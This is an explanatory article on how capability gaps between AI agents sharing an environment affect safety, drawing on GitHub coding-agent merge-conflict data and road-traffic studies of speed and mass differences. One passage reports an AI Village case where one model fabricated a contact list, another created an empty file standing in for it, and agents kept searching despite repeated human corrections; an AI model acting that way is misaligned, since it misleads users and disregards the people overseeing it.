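# Capability differences between AI agents that share an environment, and their effect on safety

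## What capability differences are and how they are measured

AI agents are programs that perceive an environment and act in it to carry out a task, and several often work in the same environment. For example, on GitHub, the website where programmers store code and change it together, coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. If two open pull requests alter the same lines, the version-control software git cannot combine them, and somebody has to resolve the conflict. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) searched 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents for pairs that were open in the same project at the same time, then tried merging one pair per project, 716 pairs in all. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs written by the same agent and 41.7%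 of pairs written by two different agents.

The two groups of pairs came from different projects, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how capable any of the agents was, so the comparison cannot show that mixing agents doubles the problems. But it raises the question, which also applies to cars and aircraft, of whether unequal capability itself changes how often agents that share an environment interfere with each other, and how much harm results.

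Capability is what an agent can do, meaning its skill at a task, its speed, and its power to change its surroundings. *Capability heterogeneity* is the spread of capability across all the agents in an environment. A *capability gap* is the difference in capability between two agents, and *parity* is a gap near zero.

### Capability apart from goals, disposition and information

Two equally capable agents can still come into conflict because they have different goals, because one lacks a fact that the other has, or because one is more reckless. Recklessness is a matter of disposition, which is how an agent tends to use its capabilities. Experiments with language models often vary capability and some of these other factors at once, since replacing one model with another changes skill, caution and knowledge together.

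Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe an experiment in which AI drivers failed because their conventions conflicted, not because they lacked skill. The researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, with cars pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on Indian rules, with cars pulling to the left. On the same simulated road, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, although each followed its own convention correctly. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

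Agents can differ in outcomes without differing in skill. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested about 107,000 unmerged pull requests against the main version of each project's code, and found that 15.43% of Copilot's conflicted with it, compared with 32.31% of Codex's. But larger changes conflicted much more often, with a rate of about 9.9% for pull requests with a median of 2 changed lines and nearly 30% for those with a median of 25. An agent whose users give it larger tasks would therefore have a higher conflict rate than an equally skilled agent given smaller ones.

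Capability also depends on where an agent works and what tools it has. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) distinguish four properties of agents: autonomy, efficacy, the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and generality. They grade efficacy, an agent's causal impact, by combining how much control the agent has within its environment with how consequential that environment is. On their scale, an agent with few available actions in the physical world gets the same grade as one with moderate control over an environment that affects the world only through human intermediaries. The same model can therefore get very different grades in different deployments. Benchmark scores for two models are a poor guide to the gap between two deployed agents if the weaker model has more consequential permissions, such as permission to delete a database.

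### Encounters, chance of harm and severity

An accounting identity splits the harm between agents into parts:

expected harm = sum over all pairs of agents of (encounters × chance of harm per encounter × severity)

An encounter is an occasion on which two agents could interfere with each other, such as one car passing another. The chance of harm is the fraction of encounters that end in harm, and severity is the average harm in those encounters. The formula is true by definition, so it explains nothing by itself, but it shows which factors a difference in capability could change. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), uses the standard version from risk management, in which risk depends on likelihood and severity. Splitting likelihood into the number of encounters and the chance of harm per encounter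 matters because a capability gap can raise one while lowering the other.

The GitHub figures show how much the first factor can count for. Xu and colleagues found 580,913 pairs of pull requests that were open at the same time, and only 2,896 of them, or 0.5%, came from two different agents. Applying the two conflict rates to these counts gives roughly 114,000 conflicts within a single agent's work and 1,200 between different agents. At twice the chance per encounter, cross-agent pairs still contribute about 1% of the conflicts, because they so rarely meet. (The multiplication is rough. Ten projects supply 91.4% of all the pairs, while the conflict rates come from a sample with one pair per project.)

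A conflict rate alone does not show how severe the conflicts are. In Ogenrwot and Businge's data, a pull request that conflicts does so in a median of 2 files but a mean of 4.36, with an average of 540 conflicting lines. The mean is higher than the median because most conflicts are small and a few are very large.

Differences in capability can affect the number of encounters between agents, the chance that each encounter causes harm, and the severity of that harm. Vehicles travelling at different speeds overtake each other, which adds encounters, and the ratio of their masses affects how badly a crash hurts the people in each. It is unclear whether capability differences raise or lower the chance of harm per encounter. A skilled agent may steer around a clumsy one, or it may fail to predict what the clumsy one will do. Agents of similar capability may fight over the same position, which is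 the idea behind research on "structural equivalence" among racing drivers. Power matters more than speed in code, where 26.8% of the file conflicts that Xu and colleagues recorded arose because one pull request had changed a file that the other had removed.

The identity covers only pairs of agents, but some harm passes along a chain. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although humans told them repeatedly that there was nothing to find. No single pair accounts for that loss. An analyst can attribute all of it to the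 pair where the error began, or add terms for larger groups, but has to state which.

### Measures of spread and of parity

The usual measure of spread is the *standard deviation*, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. It is in the same units as the capability itself, so it does not show how large the spread is relative to the mean. The *coefficient of variation* does, because it is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For example, a standard deviation of 10 km/h gives a coefficient of 0.5 for bicycles that average 20 km/h and 0.05 for racing cars that average 200 km/h. The coefficient is meaningful only on a scale where zero means "none", as it does for speed and mass.

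The *range* (strongest minus weakest) and the *strongest-to-weakest ratio* are easier to understand and sometimes more relevant, for instance when one lorry shares a road with one motorcycle. Both depend only on the strongest and weakest agents, so they don't reflect differences among the rest.

Harm happens between particular agents, but none of these numbers shows which agents are close to each other in capability. Showing that requires the *pairwise gap*, the difference in capability between two agents, for every pair. A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such gaps. Their squares always add up to *n*² times the squared standard deviation, so the standard deviation determines the total but not how it is divided among the pairs.

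For agents that compete, the commonest way to express a gap is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *D* points, then

expected score of the stronger player = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. At *D* = 0 the result is 0.5. At *D* = 200 it is 1/(1 + 0.316), or 0.76, so in a game without draws the stronger side wins about 76% of the time. Only the difference enters the formula. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating changes nothing, and for that reason a coefficient of variation of Elo ratings has no meaning. A single rating also cannot represent three agents that beat each other in a circle. And it measures who wins, which may have little to do with who crashes.

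Often the agents fall into types, and only the share of each type is known. The share of a new type, such as automated cars, is its *penetration rate*. *Entropy* summarizes the shares *p* as one number, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measured in bits. It is 0 for a population of one type, 1 for an even mixture of two types, and 0.47 for a 90:10 mixture.

Entropy has two limitations. The first is that it doesn't measure how often different agents meet. In Xu and colleagues' GitHub data, the shares of the five coding agents give an entropy of 1.50 bits, out of a possible 2.32, so the population as a whole looks well mixed. If the agents' pull requests met at random, about 53% of pairs would involve two different agents. The actual figure was 0.5%, because most projects use one agent.

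Entropy also doesn't measure how much agents differ. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (Huot, Kaisers and Lapata, 2026) gives the example of three identical agents and one outlier, where the entropy is 0.811 whether the outlier differs slightly or completely. Models with different names can still behave similarly. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

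Researchers on multi-robot teams have built measures that take into account the distance between agents' behaviour. The roboticist Tucker Balch proposed one, *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, in 2000. To compute it, one groups agents whose behaviour differs by less than some threshold, calculates the entropy of the groups, and repeats this for every threshold from zero upward. The measure is the area under the curve of entropy against threshold. For the three identical agents and the outlier at distance *d*, the entropy stays at 0.811 until the threshold reaches *d* and then drops to zero, so the measure equals 0.811 × *d* and increases with the outlier's distance.

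Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, propose a simpler measure for agents that learn by reinforcement learning, meaning by trial and reward. They show two agents the same observation, measure how far apart their action probabilities are, average over many observations, and then average over all pairs. The two measures treat duplicates differently. In a simulated navigation task with two destinations, Bettini and colleagues increased the team from two robots to eight, with half bound for each destination. Their own measure fell from 1.49 to 0.81, because many pairs now consisted of near-copies, while Hierarchic Social Entropy rose from 1.49 to 1.91. Huot and colleagues point out another weakness of averaging over pairs, which is that two tight, well-separated clusters can have the same mean distance as an even scatter.

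Both measure behaviour rather than capability, though. When Bettini and colleagues gave four robots four different destinations, then three, two and one, the diversity score fell towards zero while the robots' reward stayed the same, because the score was tracking where the robots were going. A measure can also miss a real difference in capability. Huot and colleagues describe each language model by its scores on a set of test questions and compare the profile of scores, deliberately leaving out their overall level. A model that scores 0.9 on every question and one that scores 0.3 on every question are then at distance zero, even though the first scores three times as high. A study of capability gaps needs to include that overall level.

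### Two fleets with the same standard deviation

Two groups of agents can have the same standard deviation in capability even when their ratings are distributed very differently. In an invented example, two fleets each have five agents with Elo-type ratings. The clustered fleet has four agents at 1450 and one at 1700. The stepped fleet has agents at 1350, 1450, 1500, 1550 and 1650. Both fleets have a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 100.

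| Measure | Clustered fleet | Stepped fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 1500 | 1500 |
| Standard deviation | 100 | 100 |
| Range | 250 | 300 |
| Mean pairwise gap | 100 | 140 |
| Hierarchic Social Entropy, with the rating gap as distance | 180 | 185 |
| Pairs within 25 points of each other | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Pairs at least 200 points apart | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Suppose all pairs meet equally often, and harm follows 10% of encounters between near-equals (within 25 points) but only 2% of the rest. Harm then follows 6.8% of encounters in the clustered fleet and 2% in the stepped fleet. If harm instead follows 10% of encounters between agents at least 200 points apart and 2% of the rest, the figures are 5.2% and 4.4%. The two fleets have the same standard deviation, so it can't be used to predict the difference in either case. A study that reports only the overall spread of its agents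 could not have detected an effect of parity, however strong.

### Comparing a mixed population with uniform ones

Suppose an operator runs ten strong agents, replaces five of them with weak ones, and sees accidents go up. The replacement widened the spread of capability but also lowered the average, and the lower average may explain the whole rise. To separate the two effects, the operator would need to compare all-strong, all-weak, and mixed populations of the same size in the same environment.

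Suppose a population of only strong agents has 2 accidents per 1,000 encounters and a population of only weak agents has 10. If the rate for encounters between a strong agent and a weak one were halfway between, at 6, a half-and-half population would also have a rate of 6. Suppose it actually has 9. The *composition effect*, the part of the mixed population's rate that the uniform populations' rates do not predict, is 9 − 6 = 3 accidents per 1,000 encounters. An operator who compared the mixed population only with the strong one would see a rise of 7 and attribute all of it to mixing, when 4 of the 7 came from lower average capability.

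Five strong and five weak agents form 45 pairs: 10 strong-strong, 10 weak-weak and 25 mixed. If all pairs meet equally often, and the strong-strong and weak-weak pairs behave as they did in the uniform populations, then the mixed pairs must have 11.4 accidents per 1,000 encounters, which is more than two weak agents have with each other.

If the mixed population's accident figure had been 5, the composition effect would be −1 and the figure for unlike pairs would be 4.2. Mixing would then be mildly protective, but the mixed population would still have two and a half times as many accidents as the strong one. That would be good news for someone who must accommodate the weak agents anyway, but someone free to deploy only strong agents should still do so.

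The halfway prediction is a convention. If accidents rise steeply only among the least capable agents, a uniform population of middling agents would do better than 6. Comparing the mixture with that population would hold average capability fixed more exactly, but often no suitable middling model exists. The comparison should also cover accidents per run and severity, because a mixture may change how often agents meet without changing what happens when they do.

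The GitHub data do not allow even the basic version, because the same-agent group combines five different agents. The basic version requires separate conflict rates for Codex with Codex, Cursor with Cursor, and Codex with Cursor, all in comparable projects.

### Evidence from deployed systems

General surveys of multi-agent risk offer little direct help in defining or measuring capability differences. Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguish miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to act together), conflict (agents with different goals end up worse off than necessary) and collusion (agents cooperate where cooperation is unwanted, as in a market). They add seven risk factors, including private information, network effects and weak security. Unequal capability is not one of the seven, though they list similarity between agents under network effects,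 as a source of correlated failures. They expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems improve, but warn that in conflict and collusion more capable agents may produce worse outcomes. A uniform population of strong agents is therefore not safe by default, and evaluators need to measure it as they would a mixed one.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that errors can spread from agent to agent and that agents with the same base model may fail together. Their *International AI Safety Report*, a review with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, also states that "empirical evidence for such failures in deployed systems remains limited". They doubt how far findings about older kinds of multi-agent software apply to agents built on language models.

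Part of the reason is that there has been little to observe. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues described systems of advanced agents as rare and often confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses. By mid-2026, when Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups, organisations had many agents but seldom connected them on purpose. The agents came into contact by accident, through shared documents, calendars and codebases. GitHub is a fair example of this kind of contact, but even there only 122 of the 2,807 projects had pull requests from two different agents open at once. Those data end in July 2025, when projects had only just begun to use agents from several companies.

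## Cars and trucks of different speed and mass

Road traffic has a long accident record, which deployed AI agents lack. Here, each agent is a vehicle with its driver. Researchers can directly measure how these agents differ in speed, which may affect how often they crash, and in mass, which affects how severe the crashes are.

A vehicle's speed depends only partly on its capability. A loaded truck climbing a hill, or one whose engine computer caps it at 65 mph, cannot go faster. A car driver who does 45 mph where others do 60 usually could go faster, but may be driving slowly because of age, caution or alcohol. Most traffic studies record only a vehicle's speed, so they don't separate what the vehicle can do from what its driver chooses to do.

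### The U-shaped curve

*Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (Solomon, 1964) compared the speeds of vehicles that crashed with the speeds of ordinary traffic on 600 miles of mostly two-lane rural highway in 11 US states. Field staff measured the speeds of 290,000 vehicles in ordinary traffic with concealed instruments in 1957 and 1958, then stopped the drivers further down the road to interview them. The crash data came from official reports on about 10,000 drivers over three or four years. Most of these reports included an estimate of the driver's speed before the driver noticed any danger.

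The *involvement rate* for a speed band is the number of vehicles that crashed in that band divided by the distance that all traffic drove in it. The unit is involvements per 100 million vehicle-miles, and a crash between two cars counts as two involvements.

| Travel speed (mph) | Share of daytime travel | Involvement rate, day | Involvement rate, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 or less | 0.1% | 43,238 | 23,769 |
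| 23–32 | 1.0% | 1,147 | 1,551 |
| 38–42 | 9.0% | 223 | 418 |
| 48–52 | 25.7% | 127 | 250 |
| 58–62 | 16.7% | 95 | 238 |
| 63–72 | 11.1% | 84 | 295 |
| 73 or more | 1.4% | 139 | 977 |

The average speed was 52 mph, and the daytime rate was lowest at about 65 mph. Solomon then compared each vehicle's speed with the average on its own stretch of road. The rate was lowest at or slightly above that average and rose on both sides, forming a U-shaped curve that traffic engineers have argued about ever since.

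Crash severity, by contrast, only rose with speed. Crashes injured 31 people per 100 vehicles involved at 40 mph and 70 at 65 mph. In daytime, they killed between one and four people per 100 vehicles involved at speeds below 63 mph, and 22 at speeds of 73 mph or more.

Solomon also looked at rear-end collisions between two cars, where a difference in speed should matter most. In 32% of these collisions, the two cars' speeds had differed by more than 30 mph, compared with fewer than 1% of pairs of cars in normal traffic.

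The economist Charles Lave took the argument further in 1985, when the United States had a national speed limit of 55 mph. Lave compared fatality rates across US states and found no statistically discernible relationship with average speed, but a strong one with the variance of speeds. SENSE (1998), a Canadian campaign site about photo radar, quotes the conclusion that "Variance kills, not speed." Lave accepted that faster crashes do more damage, but argued that the chance of a crash depends on how much speeds vary, because more passing means more chances to collide. This argument implies that police should act against slow drivers as well as fast ones.

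### How often vehicles pass each other

The claim that spread produces passing can be made exact. Suppose a stream of vehicles travels at speed *u*, with *k* vehicles on each kilometre of road. Relative to a driver at speed *v*, the stream moves at |*v* − *u*|. In one hour a length of |*v* − *u*| kilometres of the stream goes by, and it contains *k*|*v* − *u*| vehicles. Traffic with many speeds is a set of such streams, so the counts add up:

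passes per hour = Σ *k*ᵢ |*v* − *u*ᵢ|

Dividing by *v* gives the passes per kilometre driven. (Relative speed plays the same part in the air, where there is a third dimension.)

A truck drives at 80 km/h on a road with 10 cars per kilometre, all doing 100 km/h. The cars gain 20 km on the truck each hour, so 10 × 20 = 200 cars pass it per hour, or one every 18 seconds. The truck covers 80 km in that hour, so 2.5 cars pass it per kilometre it drives.

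A car doing 120 km/h in the same stream also takes part in 200 passes an hour, but it covers more ground, so it has only 1.7 passes per kilometre. Solomon's crash rates are per mile, and his curve is steeper on the slow side than on the fast side, as it should be if crashes are proportional to passes.

A driver passes or is passed by the fewest vehicles per hour at the median speed. Speeding up slightly increases the driver's speed relative to every slower vehicle and decreases it relative to every faster one, and at the median there are equally many of each. The engineer Ezra Hauer published an analysis of this kind in 1971, and the Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998) shows his U-shaped curve of passes alongside the crash curves. If every pass carries the same small risk, slow and fast drivers would crash more often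 even if they drove as well as everyone else, because they are involved in more passes.

The number of passes per kilometre per hour on a whole road is the sum of *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ|*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ| over all pairs of speed groups. This total depends on the number of vehicles and the mean pairwise gap in their speeds, but not on their average speed, so that gap is a better measure of spread here than the standard deviation. With 9 cars at 100 km/h and 1 truck at 80 km/h on each kilometre, there are 9 × 1 × 20 = 180 passes. With 5 cars and 5 trucks there are 500, the most that any mixture of ten such vehicles can produce.

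Solomon's figures also provide a check on the formula. His speed bands imply a daytime standard deviation of about 9 mph. If speeds followed a normal distribution, a vehicle at 20 mph would be involved in about 12 times as many passes per mile as one at the average speed, but the involvement rate in the lowest band is 340 times the rate at 48–52 mph. At 75 mph the formula gives 2.3 times as many passes, while the involvement rate was 1.1 times as high by day and 3.9 times as high at night. So a constant risk per pass cannot explain the slow end of the curve. Either a pass at a very large speed difference is far more dangerous than one at a smaller difference, or something else inflated the rates at low speeds.

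### Whether slow vehicles really crash more

Turning vehicles are the most likely reason the crash rate for slow vehicles was inflated. Solomon's team measured traffic speeds at places chosen to represent the whole section, away from anything that slowed drivers down. The crash reports covered the whole road, including its intersections and driveways. A car that slowed to 15 mph to turn and was struck from behind therefore counted as a slow vehicle that crashed, but the distance other cars drove at 15 mph before turning was almost entirely left out of the travel estimate. The lowest speed band had 0.1% of the travel and 20% of the crash involvements.

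Solomon accepted that up to half of the crash involvements between 10 and 30 mph might have occurred at intersections, but replied that removing them would not change the basic shape of the curve. Halving the rate in the lowest band still leaves it 170 times the rate at 50 mph. But his reply does not account for business entrances, of which the roads had two for every three miles.

The Research Triangle Institute tested this in 1970 on a state highway in Indiana, using trained crash investigators and speed sensors in the road surface. The sample included only 114 crashes, involving 216 vehicles. Turning vehicles were involved in 44% of the crashes. The Federal Highway Administration reports that, excluding those crashes, the risk was nearly flat for vehicles within 15 mph of the average speed. Vehicles moving much faster or slower still had six times the average risk.

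A second objection is that the speeds in the crash reports were estimates by police officers, witnesses or the drivers themselves. About 21% of the reports had no estimate, so Solomon assigned those vehicles speeds based on their other characteristics. He calculated that the curve would barely change if every driver had understated their speed by 5 mph.

Random error is a worse problem, because it can create a U-shaped risk curve where none exists. Suppose that risk is the same at every speed, that traffic speeds have a standard deviation of 8 mph, and that the speed estimates for crashed vehicles have random errors with a standard deviation of 6 mph. The estimated speeds of the crashed vehicles then have a standard deviation of 10 mph, the square root of 8² + 6², so more of these vehicles appear to have been far from the average speed than really were. The apparent crash rate at 20 mph above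 or below the average is about three times the rate at the average.

Drunk driving may partly explain a high crash rate among slow drivers at night. In a study of night-time police stops cited by the Federal Highway Administration, 48% of drivers going more than 10 mph under the limit were drunk, compared with 9% of those going 10 mph or more over it.

Two Australian studies avoided some of these problems and found no added crash risk from driving slowly. Fildes, Rumbold and Leening measured drivers' speeds unobtrusively in 1991, then stopped them and asked about their past crashes. Only drivers above the average speed reported more crashes. The study relied on drivers' memory and honesty, and it could not include anyone who had died in a crash.

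In 1997, Kloeden and colleagues used a better design, a case-control study. They studied more than 150 cars that had been in injury crashes on streets with a 60 km/h limit, and had engineers reconstruct each car's speed from evidence at the scene. They then measured the speeds of other cars at the same place, time of day and day of the week. Risk was lowest for cars near or below the median speed and rose exponentially above it. Nearly 25% of the crashed cars had been travelling faster than 72 km/h, compared with 2% of the other cars.

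That curve partly reflects how severe the crashes were, because the sample included only crashes that hurt somebody, and faster crashes are more likely to do so. The sample would leave out a slow car that caused many minor bumps. The streets were also urban, with a speed limit well below the speeds at which cars pass trucks on a highway.

SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, agrees with the newer work. In its review, studies that exclude manoeuvring vehicles find that drivers who go faster than average have a higher crash risk, while slower drivers have neither a higher nor a lower risk.

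The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they cover different ranges of speed. Fildes's team observed no vehicles as slow as the slowest in Solomon's data. The Indiana study found little difference in risk within 15 mph of the average speed, a range that includes nearly all drivers, and a large difference outside it. A vehicle that is 10 mph slower than the rest therefore probably runs little extra risk, but the newer Australian work does not overturn the older finding of extra risk for one that is 30 mph slower.

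Solomon's figures for trucks fit this reading. Trucks were several miles per hour slower than cars on average, so cars must have passed them more often. But by day their involvement rate was close to that of cars, and at night cars had nearly three times the rate of trucks with six or more tyres. Professional drivers may have offset the extra encounters, or the encounters may have added little risk.

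A clearer effect of capability appears among the cars. At the same speed, cars with weak engines had higher involvement rates than more powerful ones. At 53–62 mph by day, the rate was 168 for cars with 110 horsepower or less, 94 for cars with 111 to 170, and 113 for cars with more than 170. Solomon suggested that poor acceleration at highway speeds might explain the higher rate for cars with weak engines.

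### From individual drivers to whole roads

Lave's finding is open to a different objection because it was about states rather than drivers. An *ecological fallacy* is an inference from groups to individuals that the group data cannot support. *A Case Control Study of Speed and Crash Risk* (Davis, 2006) cites Lave's use of states as an example of how far the unit of analysis can be from the individual vehicle, and uses simulation to show how such inferences can go wrong.

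In Davis's simulation, a pedestrian runs into the street and stops in the path of a car. The car misses if it gets past before the pedestrian arrives, or if the driver can stop in time. The stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the car's speed, *t* the driver's reaction time and *a* the braking rate, so speed affects the stopping distance in every encounter. Davis ran the model with traffic measured on 25 residential streets, then looked for a relationship between each street's average speed and its probability of a collision. The estimated coefficient was 0.0053 with a standard error of 0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero, so an analyst who had only the street averages would have concluded that speed did not matter.

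The same kind of error can make variance in speed look harmful when it isn't. Suppose each driver's risk doubles with every extra 10 km/h and does not depend on anybody else's speed. Slow drivers are then the safest, and passing causes no crashes. If speeds follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the average risk is proportional to exp(*βm* + *β*²*s*²/2), where *β* = ln 2/10. At the same average speed, a road with a standard deviation of 15 km/h has a crash rate 62% higher than one with a standard deviation of 5 km/h, because the few very fast drivers add more risk than the slow ones take away. Acting against slow drivers on the first road would narrow the spread of speeds but raise the crash rate.

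Lave's side can cite several studies in reply. In 1968, Cirillo found a U-shaped curve on interstate freeways in an analysis of 2,000 vehicles that included only crashes between vehicles going in the same direction. Harkey, Robertson and Davis found one on urban roads in 1990 after excluding crashes that happened at intersections or involved alcohol, though they still relied on police estimates of speed. In Britain in 1967, Munden compared each driver's speed with the speeds of the four vehicles ahead and the four behind. Drivers who were repeatedly far above or below the local average had higher crash rates. Drivers observed only once showed no such pattern, which could mean that the risk depends more on a driver's habits than on their speed on a given day.

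ACCESS Magazine defended the variance argument by claiming that overall safety improved when Congress let states raise certain speed limits in 1987. But Davis notes that published studies of higher limits disagree, with some reporting more accidents, some fewer, and some no change.

Comparisons between roads still support the association between speed spread and crashes. SWOV accepts that roads with larger speed differences at the same time and place have more crashes, though it rejects the idea that slower drivers run a higher risk. It adds that the strength of the link is unknown, because a 2014 review of 13 studies found their methods too different to combine. *Speed, speed variation and crash relationships for urban arterials* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) used satellite positioning data to measure traffic speeds rather than guess them. Crashes were more frequent on road segments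 with higher average speeds and on segments with more speed variation. The result for average speed contradicts Lave's claim that the average does not matter. The study does not establish whether variation causes crashes, because it too compares road segments rather than drivers.

Passing could also explain only a limited amount of harm. In 1996, fewer than a third of US crashes, and 5% of fatal ones, involved vehicles travelling in the same direction. Passing can lead to other kinds of crash, such as hitting an oncoming car while overtaking on a two-lane road, so its share of fatal crashes could be above 5%. But the most common crash on rural roads is a single vehicle running off the road, and most of those have little to do with other drivers' speeds.

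### Lower speed limits for trucks

Some governments set a lower speed limit for trucks than for cars. Supporters argue that slower trucks need less distance to stop and cause less severe crashes, while opponents argue that the speed gap makes vehicles encounter each other more often. In 2004, the Virginia Transportation Research Council compared rural interstates with uniform and separate limits and found no consistent difference in safety. This is roughly what one would expect if crash risk changes little across speed gaps of 5 to 15 mph.

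US states have nevertheless been abandoning split limits. Land Line's *Split speeds on chopping block?*, from February 2026, reported that eight states still had them on at least some highways. One was Idaho, which had set a lower limit for trucks since 1998. By 2026 the limit on some of its rural interstates was 80 mph for cars and 70 mph for heavy trucks. Idaho ended the split on 1 July 2026.

Representative Doug Pickett, who sponsored the Idaho law, cited a 2005 University of Arkansas study, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Heavy-duty trucks can soon go 80 on some Idaho freeways*. The study found that a vehicle going 10 mph below the limit has 227% more "interactions" (passing or being passed) than one keeping up with traffic. The passing formula gives an increase of about that size when speeds have a standard deviation of just under 4 mph. The 227% figure counts interactions, so it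 does not show that crashes increase.

Truckers' organisations disagreed about the change. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed drivers, wants one limit for all vehicles. The Idaho Trucking Association was officially neutral on the bill, but its president, Allen Hodges, had "grave safety concerns". He pointed out that most truck tyres are rated for only 75 mph, and that the 129,000-pound loads Idaho allows need almost 200 feet more to stop at 80 mph than ordinary 80,000-pound ones. A truck also carries 31% more kinetic energy at 80 mph than at 70.

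Staff at the state's transportation department presented a study suggesting that a narrower speed gap would make collisions with commercial vehicles less likely. The department's board authorised the 80 mph limit by three votes to two, and the chair disputed that it would narrow the gap.

He had a point, since a higher limit does not make trucks faster. Hodges said that more than 70% of the association's members did not plan to speed up, and many companies fit their trucks with governors that cap the speed. Suppose each mile of road has 8 cars at 80 mph and 2 trucks at 70, and 30% of the trucks now speed up to 80. The number of passes per mile of road falls from 160 an hour to about 120. About 8 of those are trucks passing other trucks, which never happened when all the trucks drove at 70. Two trucks blocking both lanes side by side, which lawmakers had heard complaints about, could therefore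 become more common even though there are fewer passes in total.

A speed limiter prevents a vehicle from exceeding a set speed, whatever the driver chooses. In 2016 two US agencies, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed requiring limiters on vehicles above 26,000 pounds. They considered limits of 60, 65 and 68 mph, and estimated that a 65 mph limit would save 63 to 214 lives a year.

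That estimate counted only the reduction in crash severity. The agencies could not determine whether slower trucks would crash less often because they could stop sooner, or more often because cars would hit them from behind. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, supported the rule because lower speeds mean less energy in a crash, and observed that cars and trucks already travel at different speeds. Most opponents worried about the difference in speed. When FMCSA announced in 2022 that it would go ahead with a new version of the rule, it received 15,638 comments, more than 15,000 of which included statements against the plan.

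In July 2025 the agencies dropped both proposals. FMCSA and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025) says one reason was that they still had no reliable estimate of either effect on the number of crashes. It adds that automatic emergency braking may prevent some of the same crashes, that a federal cap would undercut states' authority over speed limits, and that if trucks were slower, more of them might be needed to carry the same goods. Operators can still use the limiters that recent heavy vehicles already have. Congress has shown no sign of reviving the mandate. A highway bill that a House committee approved 62 to 2 in 2026 leaves it out, according to Land Line's *'Pro-trucker' highway bill advances to House floor*.

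The agencies' position follows from the evidence. They could put a range on the effect of speed on crash severity, because that effect is a matter of physics, but sixty years of work on the U-shaped curve had not given them a usable number for how a speed gap between vehicles affects how often they crash.

### What a difference in mass does

The effect of mass is easier to establish, because it follows from conservation of momentum. Two vehicles with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ collide head-on at speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂ and lock together. Their common speed afterwards, in the first vehicle's direction, is (*m*₁*v*₁ − *m*₂*v*₂)/(*m*₁ + *m*₂). Subtracting this from *v*₁ gives

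speed change of vehicle 1 = closing speed × *m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂)

where the closing speed is *v*₁ + *v*₂. The other vehicle's change has *m*₁ on top. Each vehicle's share of the closing speed is therefore the other vehicle's share of the total mass.

When a 1,200 kg car and a 2,400 kg car collide head-on at 45 km/h each and lock together, the wreck moves at 15 km/h in the heavier car's original direction. The heavier car slows by 30 km/h, while the lighter car goes from 45 km/h forwards to 15 km/h backwards, a change of 60 km/h.

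A vehicle's change of speed in a crash is a good predictor of injury. Bowie and Walz analysed seven years of US crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, in results reproduced by the Federal Highway Administration. Serious injuries occurred in 2.6 of every 100 people whose vehicle changed speed by 17–32 km/h, and in 27.9 of every 100 at 49–64 km/h. By those figures, people in the light car are about eleven times as likely to be seriously injured as people in the heavy one.

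Joksch found in 1993 that a driver's risk of dying in a crash increases with the fourth power of the speed change, so doubling the change multiplies the risk by 16. Because the risk rises so steeply, unequal masses increase the total harm as well as shifting it toward the lighter car. If two cars of equal mass collide head-on at a closing speed of 90 km/h, each changes speed by 45 km/h. If we count each driver's risk in that crash as 1, the total is 2. If one car is instead twice as heavy as the other, the light car changes speed by 60 km/h and the heavy car by 30 km/h. The light car's driver then has a risk of (60/45)⁴ = 3.16 and the heavy car's driver a risk of (30/45)⁴ = 0.20, for a total of 3.36, which is 68% more.

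On these figures, mixing equal numbers of light and heavy cars raises deaths per head-on crash at 90 km/h by 34%, even if the cars crash no more often. In a fleet of only light or only heavy cars, each such crash has a total risk of 2. In the mixed fleet, if cars meet at random, half of the crashes are between unlike cars, and the average total is 2.68. The calculation treats mass as the only difference between the cars. Heavier cars are usually also longer, with more metal to crumple before the cabin does, so in reality a uniform heavy fleet would do better than a uniform light one.

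When vehicles travel in the same direction, the closing speed is the difference between their speeds. In a collision, each vehicle's speed changes by the closing speed multiplied by the other vehicle's share of their combined mass. An 80,000-pound truck has 20 times the mass of a 4,000-pound car, so the car's speed changes by 95% of the closing speed. If the car runs into the back of a truck going 10 mph slower, it loses 9.5 mph, and in Bowie and Walz's data about 1 person in 100 is seriously injured at that speed change. A 10 mph gap is thus fairly harmless in itself, provided that nobody loses control or swerves into something else. With a 30 mph gap, the car loses nearly 29 mph, and 11 people in 100 are seriously injured. In a head-on collision with both vehicles doing 60 mph, the car's speed changes by 114 mph and the truck's by 6.

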